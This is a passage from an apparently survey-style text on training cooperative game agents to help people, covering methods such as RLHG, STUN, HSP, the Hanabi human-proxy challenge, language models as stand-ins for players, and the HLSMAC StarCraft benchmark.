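Gao and colleagues call this improvement the *human gain* and their method reinforcement learning from human gain (RLHG). Training works as follows:

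1. The ordinary agents play alongside a human model, a program that stands in for the player. The agents don't change at this stage. A network learns to predict the player's return from the state $s$; call its prediction $V_0(s)$.
2. The program freezes this network and starts to fine-tune the agents. For each action, it computes the gain $\Delta = G^H - V_0(s)$.
3. Another network learns $\hat\Delta(s)$, the average gain of the actions whose gain was positive.
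4. The program adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to $A + \alpha(\Delta - \hat\Delta)$, where $A$ is how much better the task went than expected.

Half of the fine-tuning matches include the human model. The other half have only agents, because training only on helping made the agents worse at winning.

The comparison method, human reward enhancement (HRE), trains on the player's whole return, but it subtracts a prediction of that return before updating the policy, a routine way to reduce noise. The prediction is based on how the agents play now, not on how they played originally. For example, if the agent currently ignores the player 80% of the time and takes each of the other two actions 10% of the time, the player's average return is 6.1.

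| Agent's action | Player's return | Gain | Human part of the update, HRE | Human part of the update, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the player | 6 | 0 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Escorts the player | 8 | 2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Takes the monster | 5 | −1 | −1.1 | −3 |

The last two columns differ by 1.9 in every row. Subtracting the same amount from every action in a state doesn't change the average policy update, so in theory both methods push the agent equally strongly towards escorting. RLHG may still train better in practice, because each update uses a limited batch of matches and the program also limits how much the policy can change. Gao and colleagues don't isolate the cause.

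They also write that the policy update leaves out actions without a positive gain, though neither their formula nor their pseudocode does this. If the update did leave them out, only escorting would remain in the example, and its human term is 0, so the agent would learn nothing about helping.

The gain also depends on how the ordinary agents behave. If they sometimes get in the player's way, an agent can achieve a gain just by staying out of it. In one match that Gao and colleagues examined, the ordinary agent competed with the player for a monster, while the RLHG agent left it alone. The predicted gain peaked when the player took the monster.

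### The tests in Honor of Kings

The ordinary agent, Wukong, trains only to win and plays at the level of the top 1% of players. In every test, four copies of one agent teamed up with either a person or the human model against a fixed team of four Wukong agents and a human model.

Each type of agent played 10,000 matches with the human model. HRE and RLHG agents both improved the model's results on all four goals, and RLHG agents improved most of them more. But HRE's win rate fell sharply because its agents followed the human model for the whole match. RLHG agents also followed it more than Wukong did, but they won only slightly less often.

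The 30 players, half in the top 1% and half in the top 30%, then played 20 matches each. They had Wukong teammates in some matches and RLHG teammates in others, without knowing which. Gao and colleagues left out HRE because it won so rarely, and they slowed the agents' reactions to match those of strong human players. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and 3 means "close to teaming up with human teammates".

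| | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, RLHG | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |
| Rating of the gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

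With RLHG teammates, the weaker players did better on all four goals than the stronger players did with Wukong. But win rates were lower with RLHG than with Wukong, by 5.3 percentage points for the stronger group and 4 for the weaker one. These percentages fit 150 matches per column, which is what an even split would give. If so, players won 129 of 300 matches with Wukong and 115 of 300 with RLHG. With so few matches, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 12.5 points to a gain of about 3. The simulated matches also showed a small drop, so some loss is likely, but its size with real players is uncertain.

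The players' preference for RLHG is much clearer. They received $5 per match and another $2 for a win, so they preferred these teammates even though losing cost them money. But players were told in the instructions that their teammates would help them with their individual goals, which Wukong was never trained to do, so some of its low ratings may reflect disappointed expectations. The ratings show that people liked agents trained to help, but because no person played with HRE, we can't tell whether counting only the gain made the difference.

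This is an early result from one game, and training took about 52 hours on 288 graphics processors. Every player got agents trained for the same four goals, regardless of how that player had voted. Gao and colleagues deliberately did not address how to find out what a particular person wants. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have worked on that problem, though the four below use simulated teammates instead of people.

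### A hidden goal that changes

*ColorGrid* (2025) is a simple game for testing whether a helper can infer its teammate's goal. A 32×32 grid contains blocks of three colours. At any time, collecting a block of one colour earns points, and collecting a block of either other colour loses a point. Both agents get the same reward whichever of them collects the block. The leader, who stands in for a person, knows the good colour, and the follower has to work it out by watching the leader. The good colour changes with a probability of about 2% per step, or once every 48 steps on average. The hidden goal is the game score itself, so the game doesn't test what happens when a person's goal conflicts with the score.

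The developers trained followers with IPPO alongside an already trained leader whose policy stayed fixed. They tried three values for the good colour. A block picked at random has a one-in-three chance of being good, so the three versions differ in how much random collecting is worth.

| Good colour | Other colours | Average for a random block | How likely a block must be good to be worth taking | What the follower learned |
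|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | Over 20% | Collect everything |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | Over 33% | Often collect the good colour, with some mistakes |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | Over 50% | Collect nothing |

In the last version, the follower loses points by collecting until it can read the leader fairly well. It learns to stop collecting before then, and so has no more experience to learn from. In the first version, collecting everything already earns points, and training converges on that behavior.

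All three followers did much worse than a simple rule that goes to the nearest block of whichever colour the leader collected last. The leader's behaviour therefore contained enough information to do better, but the learning algorithm failed to use it. This comparison used only one training run per version and tested only IPPO.

Phasing in the penalty for wrong colours helped when both agents could see the goal. The final reward was −1.0 with the full penalty from the start and 32.8 with a penalty that rose gradually from zero. It reached 48.8 when the agents also practised predicting the good colour. But followers that couldn't see the goal went back to collecting nothing as the penalty rose. Starting with a follower that had trained with the goal visible gave better scores than starting from scratch.

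The changing goal can't be the only difficulty, because rewards were about the same whether the good colour never changed or had a 75% chance of changing at every step. Even when it never changed, the follower failed to learn the simple strategy of collecting one colour.

### Recognising a teammate's reward

A helper that learns by trial and error has to work out what its teammate wants while also learning how to help. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates these two tasks. The helper first trains with simulated teammates that have many different rewards, and it receives each teammate's reward as an input. When it meets an unknown teammate, it estimates that teammate's reward and uses the estimate as the input, with no further training.

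To make the estimate, their program, STUN, compares the teammate's behaviour with stored examples from agents whose rewards it knows:

$$p(R \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \propto p(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} K(x_i, x_j)\,w_j(R)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the teammate's observations paired with the action it took, and $x_j$ is a stored example. $K$ is large when the two are similar, and the weight $w_j(R)$ is large when the reward behind the example is close to $R$. Suppose the teammate is at first equally likely to be cautious or aggressive, and each of its first two moves has a similarity score of 0.2 with the cautious examples and 0.6 with the aggressive ones. Multiplying the scores for the two moves gives 0.04 for cautious and 0.36 for aggressive, so the probability that the teammate is aggressive is 0.36 / (0.04 + 0.36), or 90%.

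The helper then acts on the average of the plausible rewards, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the most likely one. If the teammate is cautious with probability 60%, the helper plans for a mixture of the two styles that gives caution 60% of the weight. When rewards are weighted sums of known parts, this gives the highest expected return. The proof assumes that the estimate is correct on average, which is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data.

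The teammates were trained agents in a predator-prey game and in StarCraft battles. Zhang and colleagues changed the StarCraft score to reward cautious teammates for their own side's health and aggressive ones for damage to the enemy. In one battle, STUN had the highest average reward with nine of the eleven kinds of teammate. Its overall average was 2.31, compared with 2.07 for the best helper with a fixed style and 1.80 for the best helper that had trained on many rewards but didn't estimate which reward currently applied. These figures measure the teammates' own rewards, not how often the team won.

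STUN needs a list of possible reward components. If a teammate wants something that is not on the list, such as keeping one particular unit alive, STUN would still estimate their goal as a mix of caution and aggression.

### Separating what people want from how they treat others

Inferring people's goals from their behaviour is harder when they also react to one another. Suppose chef A usually leaves the cooking pot free for chef B, who loves cooking. Chef A may dislike cooking or may be doing B a favour, and an agent trained to help A must distinguish between the two. If A starts using the pot when working with chef C, who has no interest in cooking, A was probably doing B a favour. Watching more shifts with only A and B may not settle the question.

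Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, make this idea precise. They assume that agent $i$ in a group of $n$ agents maximises:

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

The "intrinsic reward" $r_i$ represents the agent's own goals, not a bonus from a designer. $\lambda_i$ is the agent's level of altruism. At 0 the other agents' welfare doesn't count, at 1 their average welfare counts as much as the agent's own, and at −1 harm to them counts as much as benefit to the agent.

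They prove that having one more agent than a group needs is enough to determine every $\lambda_i$ exactly and every $r_i$ up to a constant, as long as each agent is observed in two different groups and the agents behave differently enough in them. The proof assumes that the agents know what the others want, respond to one another almost optimally, and are equally kind to everyone, which rules out a chef who dislikes only one colleague.

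In random three-player games, the main method had an altruism error of 0.024 when it observed four different groups and 0.352 when it observed one group for the same total number of episodes. Random guessing would give an error of 1. A second method had an error of 0.059 after observing a single group, so observing several groups isn't always essential, although this method did less well in four-player games.

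The practical test used a small version of Overcooked with three selfish or slightly hostile simulated chefs, who worked two at a time. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred what each chef wanted, replaced one with an AI partner and chose how altruistic the partner would be. When they had data from all three pairs, making the partner more altruistic reliably left the remaining chef better off.

With MAMQL, an existing method that had data from only one pair, a higher setting didn't help the chef and sometimes did harm. This can happen if the method mistakes hostility for a preference. For example, if a chef held back deliveries to annoy a colleague, the method might infer that the chef dislikes deliveries, and a "kind" partner would then try to prevent them.

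### Preferences about how the helper works

Even a helper given a full description of what a person wants may not act on it. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot arm that scratches an itch, brushes teeth, feeds a person, washes an arm or repositions a weak arm. The simulated person can move an arm or their head to make the job easier, but may have tremors, weak joints or a limited range of motion. These people also differ in how much force and speed they like and how much they mind repeated touching.

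These preferences can conflict with the task reward. For scratching, the task reward is highest at a force of 3 newtons, but a simulated person may prefer 1 to 2 newtons and get much less reward for force outside that range. If the robot presses with 3 newtons, the person gets about 1% of the reward for that preference. Reducing the force to 2 newtons gives the person the full reward and lowers the part of the task reward that depends on force by only about 7%.

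The robot receives the preferences as seven numbers and doesn't have to infer them. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained it with five simulated people, chosen because they cared most about speed, and tested it with 625 others. Its returns were clearly lower with the new people, and nearly all of the difference came from the preference reward, so it had learned to do the task with new people but not in the way they liked. The gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more people, or when the training and test groups were drawn at random from the same population. The researchers chose the five people to make the test hard, so the result doesn't estimate the gap that a well-planned training programme would leave.

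### Signs that a helper is failing

A helper that takes over can be hard to spot from the team's score, because the score may go up. In *ColorGrid*, an agent that learned faster than its partner collected the good blocks near the partner, and the partner ended up collecting nothing. A designer can detect this by counting what the person does, such as their kills, blocks or deliveries. Constant following, as with HRE, is a related warning sign, but it can look like attentiveness, so the designer should check both how often the helper follows the person and whether the team still wins.

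Passive waiting can be just as hard to detect, because a follower that collects nothing doesn't reduce the leader's points, and the pair can still score respectably. The simplest way to check whether the helper is helping is to replace it with an agent that does nothing and see whether the person does worse.

A helper may also keep pursuing a goal that the person has dropped. For example, if the good colour changes and the leader needs six steps to reach a block of the new colour, a follower that copies the leader's last colour and collects a block every three steps will pick up two wrong ones in the meantime, and the team loses 2 points. STUN took 5 to 10 epochs to adjust when its teammates' rewards changed every 20 epochs, so it was catching up for a quarter to half of the time.

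RLHG cannot detect such a change because its goals are fixed before training. Gao and colleagues added a switch that makes the agents concentrate on winning when they estimate that the team is in a poor position, but it responds to the state of the match, not to the player's wishes. Researchers can test for this failure by changing the simulated person's goal partway through an episode, then measuring how long the helper takes to respond and how many points the person loses in the meantime.

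## Building stand-ins for people and checking them

A helper agent needs a partner to practise with, and training takes far more games than people can play. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trained each of their Overcooked agents for 100 million steps, or 250,000 games of 400 steps each. If each game took one minute, a person would have to play for over 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to train a single agent. Researchers therefore use *human proxies*, trained or programmed agents that stand in for people, like the human model that played alongside the Honor of Kings agents.

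### Training partners and test partners

A proxy can be a partner for training the agent or for testing it. A training partner can be unrealistic as long as the agent learns something useful from it, but the agent's performance with a test partner has to predict how it will do with people.

The same proxy should not be used to both train and test an agent, because the agent learns whatever raises its score with its training partner, including how to exploit that partner's quirks. Suppose a simulated chef always steps left when someone blocks its way. An agent that trains with this chef can learn to walk straight ahead. It will do well in a test with the same chef, but real cooks may step right or stand still.

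Testing with new partners made in the same way only partly solves this. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains with 16 partners in Overcooked and tests with a separate group made by the same procedure, plus a partner that imitates people. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) measured how much the procedure for making partners matters. They used a version of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They made partners in four ways, trained each agent with one kind, and tested every agent with new partners of all four kinds.

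Two of the four are standard methods. In *population-based training*, the partners are a group of agents that learn with one another. In *fictitious co-play* (FCP), the partners are agents that trained in *self-play*, meaning only with each other, along with earlier, less skilled versions of those agents. Agents from population-based training averaged 277.9 points with new partners of the kind they trained with and 242.9 with the other kinds. FCP agents averaged 280.1 and 232.6.

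Much of this drop occurred because some of the unfamiliar partners had human-like delays, and every agent scored worst with those partners. Without them, the reported averages imply drops of only about 10 and 22 points. Even a drop of that size could change which of two similar agents looks better.

### Imitating recorded play

The most direct way to build a proxy is *behavioural cloning*, in which a network learns to predict what people did in recorded games. For each turn, the network receives what the player could see and outputs a probability for every legal action. Training raises the probability of the action the player took.

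*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) did this for Hanabi with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The players follow H-Group's conventions, although they mix and adapt them, and average about 23 points out of 25. The network keeps a memory of the game so far. During training, the program randomly swaps the suits' colours so that the network learns to treat all suits alike.

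On games not used in training, the networks correctly predicted 67% of moves with two players and 51% with three. But when they played with copies of themselves, they often made three wrong plays, which loses a Hanabi team all its points. This happened in 11% and 18% of games for the two-player networks, and in 76% and 66% for the three-player ones.

Even a low error rate can produce many such failures. If a team makes a wrong play on 2% of turns, independently of what happened before, it makes at least three wrong plays in about 14% of 65-turn games. At a 5% error rate, the share is 64%. In practice, the errors are not independent, because a mistake leads to positions that good players rarely reach, so the network has few examples of them to learn from.

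Imitation can also miss much of the variety in human play. Yu and colleagues examined the imitation models that Overcooked researchers commonly use, which come from the game's developers. They measured the share of onions each player put in the pot and the share of soups each delivered. The models' games covered only a small part of the range in the human games, because a single model has trouble reproducing several distinct styles.

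### Reinforcement learning that stays close to human play

To make the proxies less fragile, Dizdarević and colleagues continued training the Hanabi networks with IPPO in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. Training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{BC}\,\|\,\pi_{HP}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

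$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}}$ falls as the game score improves. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the proxy's policy $\pi_{HP}$ is from the imitation policy $\pi_{BC}$. The final proxies used a weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3.

Suppose the imitation policy hints with probability 70%, discards with 20% and plays with 10%. If the proxy changes these to 50%, 40% and 10%, the penalty is 0.10. If it almost stops hinting, at 1%, 89% and 10%, the penalty is 2.68. So the proxy can adjust how often it makes each move, but the penalty is large if it nearly drops a move that people make often.

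Dizdarević and colleagues also trained two-player agents with different weights, all starting from one imitation network that predicted 67.4% of human moves.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Games with no points | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 66.3% |
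| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

With no penalty, the agent never lost all its points, but it no longer played like people. It outscored the imitation network when each played with a copy of itself, but the two did badly together. With a penalty weight of 0.70, the agent predicted people well but kept some of the imitation network's fragility.

### How closely the Hanabi proxies match people

The challenge uses four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Each scored zero in at most 0.34% of games with copies of itself. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, and the three-player proxies averaged 20.9 and 21.2.

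The extra training somewhat reduced the proxies' accuracy. They predicted 63% of human moves with two players and 44% with three, about 4 and 7 percentage points less than with imitation alone. Hanabi often allows several sensible moves, so it also helps to check whether the person's move was among the proxy's top two predictions. With two players, it was 82% of the time.

Dizdarević and colleagues then compared the proxies with people on two habits. In two-player games, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when a hint token was available, and the two proxies did so on 45% and 48%. People knew 44% of the colours and ranks of the cards they played, while the proxies knew 43% and 44%. In three-player games, the proxies were also within 3 percentage points of people. These averages are easy to match, though, since a team could hint just as often about the wrong cards.

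They went through one game move by move and judged that 58 of its 66 moves followed the conventions. One player saved a red 5 that was on its teammate's chop. The other later had a playable blue 3 but made other moves on three consecutive turns.

Their remaining test paired the proxies with the imitation networks. In one three-player comparison, an imitation network scored 7.2 with copies of itself and 18.9 with two proxies, so the proxies had kept conventions that the network could follow. But the proxies started as copies of imitation networks, so this result is better evidence about what the extra training preserved than about people. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need to be tested with people.

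### Results of the Hanabi challenge

To keep the test partners from becoming training partners, the organisers host the proxies online and don't release them. Entrants can train on 3,079 published games. They register each test in advance and get 1,000 games with the proxies for each team size. The organisers tested these methods themselves:

| Method | Mean score, two players | Mean score, three players |
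|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitation network | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| FCP | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then regularised IPPO | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| IPPO in self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with H-Group's conventions in the prompt | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.31 |
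| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning trains agents to avoid arbitrary conventions, so that a stranger can interpret their moves. Other-Play stops an agent from relying on differences that don't matter, such as which suit is red. A *best response* is an agent trained to do as well as possible with a given partner. The organisers tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, on only 100 games, so its scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

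Human data may still help, even though the best two-player method used none. When the organisers trained a best response to an imitation network that had learned from the full dataset, it scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies. Some of that improvement probably reflects better knowledge of how people play, but some may come from sharing data with the test partners, an overlap the challenge tries to prevent.

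Entrants can also have their agents predict human moves in unseen games. In the two-player tests, the imitation network made the best predictions of any method limited to the published games but had the lowest score. The best response to an imitation network predicted human moves badly but scored 19.41. Proxies and teammates need different tests because only a proxy has to play like a person to be good.

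### Partners with hidden preferences

All the partners in an FCP pool try to maximise the game score, but people may have other preferences. Yu and colleagues demonstrate the problem in an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato, where onion soup and tomato soup earn the same points but the tomatoes are farther away. Every FCP partner learned to cook onion soup. The agent trained with them added onions to pots where its partner had already put tomatoes, and mixed soups earn nothing.

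Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each training partner a private reward made from counts of events in the game:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2) = \phi(s,a_1,a_2)^{\top} w$$

Here $\phi$ records which events happened at a step, such as placing an onion or delivering a soup, and $w$ gives the points for each. Suppose a partner gets 10 points for each tomato it puts in the pot, −10 for each onion, and the normal 20 for a soup. A tomato soup that it makes alone is worth 50 points to it, and an onion soup is worth −10. Training works as follows:

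1. The program draws 36 sets of weights at random. For each set, it trains a biased partner on the private reward, alongside an agent that maximises the game score.
2. It keeps 18 biased partners whose event counts differ most from one another.
3. It adds 18 partners that maximise the game score, from an FCP variant called MEP that rewards variety within the pool.
4. It trains the final agent on the game score with partners drawn at random from this pool of 36.

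The mixture of partners matters more than their number. In Counter Circuit, the most complex onion-only kitchen, the final agent averaged 107 points when paired with an imitation model. Skipping step 2 increased the pool to 54 partners but lowered the score to 84. With only biased partners in the pool, the score was 97.

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is part of an equilibrium under some private reward. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner. It also allows much more complicated rewards than the weighted event counts used in the experiments, for which a designer still has to think of the right events.

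They tested the agents with imitation models, scripted partners and 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. The table compares HSP with the best of FCP, MEP and a third way of making a varied pool.

| Partner in the test | Kitchen | HSP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | Counter Circuit | 107 | 110 |
| Script that places only tomatoes | Distant Tomato | 278 | 23 |
| People | Counter Circuit | About 155 | About 134 |
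| People | Many Orders | 383 | 324 |
| People who chose onions | Distant Tomato | 340 | 344 |

The scripted partners weren't used in training and played differently from every partner in the pool. But the private rewards could include points for placing tomatoes, so a partner that favors tomatoes wasn't completely unfamiliar. The results with people are better evidence. In Distant Tomato, HSP agents correctly added 1.41 tomatoes per game to pots that already had some, and the other agents never did. With people who preferred onions, HSP agents did almost as well as the others. Twelve people per kitchen is a small sample, though, and over 90% of the volunteers had never played Overcooked.

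### Later partner pools

Several newer methods try to cover more of what a partner might do. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains its agent, TALENTS, using multiple partner pools, one of which has 24 partners with different behaviour preferences, and tests it with both agents and people. With agent partners, TALENTS scored higher than the comparison methods in three of four kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where the layout already divides the work.

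*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews Cross-Environment Cooperation, a method that varies the kitchens instead, so that an agent has to learn general habits of cooperation. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners. Its agent outperformed existing methods in the five original kitchens, both with other trained agents and with imitation proxies. The researchers also tested it with people in two of those kitchens.

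*PopGen* (2026) tests agents with partners that have fixed habits. One partner fills the pot but never starts the cooking or serves a soup. With this partner, an agent trained by self-play fetched a dish about 22 times per game but never started the pot and served nothing. An agent trained with the paper's new method served 0.72 soups per game, which is still very few. With another partner that only fetched and served, the new agent put about five onions per game in the pot, while the self-play agent put in none.

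### Language models as stand-ins

All these proxies need either recordings or a new round of training for each game, whereas a language model needs only a description of the game and a request to choose an action. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) notes that social scientists and market research firms already use language models as cheap substitutes for people.

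Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, tested the idea in a Stag Hunt on a 5×5 grid. Two hunters earn 5 points each if they catch the stag together, and a hare is worth 1 point. Three language models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and Mixtral 8x22B) each received the distances between hunters and animals on 15 boards and answered "Stag" or "Hare". Their answers were compared with those of two game theory experts and 30 people with little knowledge of the subject, which came from an earlier study.

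They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The larger Llama model agreed with the experts on 120 of 150 decisions, or 80%. Expected chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is $(0.80-0.50)/(1-0.50) = 0.60$. Mixtral's kappa was 0.58. The ordinary participants agreed with the experts on 79 of 150, for a kappa of 0.07.

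The models' agreement with experts counts against using them as stand-ins for ordinary players, who chose very differently from the experts. Justus and Baber treat that agreement as support for using the models as human proxies, but an agent trained with a partner that picks the expert's target 80% of the time won't be ready for people who pick it 53% of the time.

In a second experiment, they added a line such as "You are risk averse" to the prompt, and both larger models shifted towards hares or stags as instructed. Such prompts can therefore create partners with different styles. However, the experiment measured the overall balance of hares and stags, so a model could match a cautious person's total while choosing hares on different boards. They also set the models to always give their most likely answer, so asking the same question 30 times would not simulate 30 people.

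In the last experiment, 10 people each played nine rounds, moving around the grid towards a target. Justus and Baber looked at drawings of the routes and judged that the models moved much as people did. They give no numerical measure of similarity and list a direct comparison with people as future work.

Studies of other games in 2026 had mostly discouraging results. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested small open models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, in a repeated game where each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. People cooperated much more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the models either cooperated a lot in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. Giving the models the history of the game or describing the game differently did not make them consistently human-like.

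Coordination seems to be a particular weakness of language models as stand-ins for people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects earlier comparisons, including one in which GPT-4 and other models did worse than people in Battle of the Sexes, a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places. Models newer than GPT-4 aren't necessarily better stand-ins. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews cases where models matched the overall distribution of human choices, but also evidence that more capable models behave more deterministically. People vary, so a more consistent model can be a less realistic stand-in.

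### Checking a proxy

Whatever the method, researchers should check a proxy against people whose games it did not learn from:

1. Compare how often the proxy and people take each action in similar situations.
2. Pair both with partners they have never met and compare the scores.
3. Have both play with the same candidate agents and see whether they put the agents in the same order.

Differences in action frequencies are hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ from each other. Simmons and colleagues measured this variation when they tested their simulated partners, which have human-like delays. These partners see the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to act and then pause before the next input. They also miss small changes in speed and angle. Twenty people, 45 of these partners and 45 agents without these delays or perceptual limits played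 Lunar Lander alone, and the researchers compared them on 22 features, such as how long they pressed each control.

By their distance measure, two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart. The delayed partners were 4.12 from the people, and the agents without limits were 7.41 from them. The delays made play more human but left a clear gap. The overall distance can also shrink while individual features become less human. People touched neither control 45% of the time, as did the agents without limits, but the delayed partners did so only 31% of the time. Everyone played alone, so these results don't measure how people respond to a teammate.

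A proxy can fail the second check by scoring too low or too high. If people average 18 points with an unfamiliar Hanabi partner, a proxy that averages 5 with that partner is too fragile, and one that averages 23 makes the partner look better than it is.

When a proxy is used to choose between candidate agents, it matters most that it ranks them correctly. In Counter Circuit, the imitation model scored 3 points more with MEP than with HSP, while people scored about 20 points more with HSP. With four agents, a proxy that swaps only the best two orders five of the six pairs correctly but still picks the wrong agent.

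Simmons and colleagues point out that researchers rarely run this check. They plan a study in which 100 people will play with all four of their agent types, partly to see whether people rank the agents the same way the artificial partners did.

### What a proxy cannot show

Even a proxy that passes all three checks can't show whether people like the result. In Yu and colleagues' Coordination Ring kitchen, people scored about the same with all four methods but clearly preferred MEP and HSP to the other two. Their most common complaint was that players blocked each other. In another kitchen with similar scores, they strongly preferred HSP. Earlier volunteers had felt uncomfortable with agents that moved much faster than they did and left them little to do, so the researchers slowed the agents down.

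This limits what proxies can show about the outcomes people want beyond the score. The scripted tomato partner keeps placing tomatoes whether or not the agent spoils the soup, and the only sign of a problem is a lower score. A person might be annoyed even if the score stayed the same, or might happily switch to onions after one explanation. People also change over repeated games. The Hanabi proxies can respond to earlier events in the current game but carry nothing over to the next, so they can't show whether a person would learn to work with an agent or give up on it.

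## Testing for the desired outcome on benchmark scenarios

A *benchmark* is a shared set of test games that lets research groups compare their methods. Most benchmarks for cooperative agents report a win rate or a game score, and neither measures whether a team does what people want beyond winning. To test for such an outcome, researchers need a way to measure it, games that a team can win without producing it, and partners that the agents haven't trained with.

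### Games that a team can win the wrong way

In the landmark game, both solutions score 10, so an unguided team will probably put robot 1 on the left in about half of its training runs. A guided team has to do so in more than half. Researchers can make the test harder by gradually lowering the score for the operator's solution and seeing when the team stops choosing it.

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 12 StarCraft scenarios based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of ruses. In one scenario, an enemy army attacks the team's base while the team's soldiers are too far away to save it. If the soldiers approach the enemy's base, the attackers turn back to defend it, arriving in scattered groups that the team can defeat one at a time. The game rewards winning and fighting well, but not using the stratagem.

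Hong and colleagues ran 21 learning algorithms on the scenarios and added five metrics to the win rate:

- Target proximity frequency (TPF) measures how often the team's units are close to a critical target, such as the enemy's main building.
- Target directional alignment (TDA) measures how far the units' overall movement takes them towards the target. If the target is 10 units east of a soldier's starting point and the soldier finishes 6 units east and 8 north, its value is 0.6.
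- Ability utilisation frequency (AUF) counts the special abilities the team uses per game.
- Critical target damage (CTD) is the damage to critical targets as a share of their health.
- Unit survival rate (USR) is the share of the team's units still alive at the end.

The formula for TPF can only give values between 0 and 1, but the reported values reach the hundreds, so they are probably counts of game steps.

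In the scenario "Secretly March to Chencang", four enemy Hellbats, armed with flamethrowers, march on the team's base. The team has 16 Zerglings, small fighters that can hide underground. It wins by destroying the enemy's base or killing all the Hellbats. The intended solution is for the Zerglings to let the Hellbats pass, by hiding or taking another route, and then attack the enemy's base. An algorithm called RIIT won 93% of its games another way. In the replay, a few Zerglings distracted most of the Hellbats while the other Zerglings attacked the Hellbats one at a time, and the Zerglings then went on to the base.

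| Measure | RIIT | dTAPE | Human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 93% | 49% | 100% |
| TPF | 91 | 253 | 331 |
| TDA | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 |
| AUF | 25 | 39 | 0 or 2 |
| CTD | 0.32 | 0.73 | 1 |
| USR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1 |

The damage figures show the difference most clearly. If the critical target is the enemy's base, RIIT's average damage of 0.32 means that it destroyed the base in at most 32% of games. It won 93% of games, so it must have won at least 61% of them by killing the Hellbats. dTAPE, another of the 21 algorithms, won about half as often as RIIT but did more than twice as much damage to the target, so it may have come closer to carrying out the stratagem.

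TDA can't distinguish the two approaches because it uses only the start and end of each unit's path. A charge through the Hellbats and a detour around them get the same value if they finish in the same place, although the detour is the point of the stratagem.

Counting how often a team uses an ability has a similar weakness. In "Kill with a Borrowed Sword", the team should take control of the enemy's strongest unit, the Colossus. Nearly every algorithm used the mind-control ability once per game, as the human did, but their win rates ranged from 0 to 100%. The count doesn't show which unit the team controlled or what it did next. In "Shut the Door to Catch the Thief", the count is more useful. The human lowered a barrier once to let the enemy in and raised it once to trap them, while several algorithms used the barrier hundreds of times per game.

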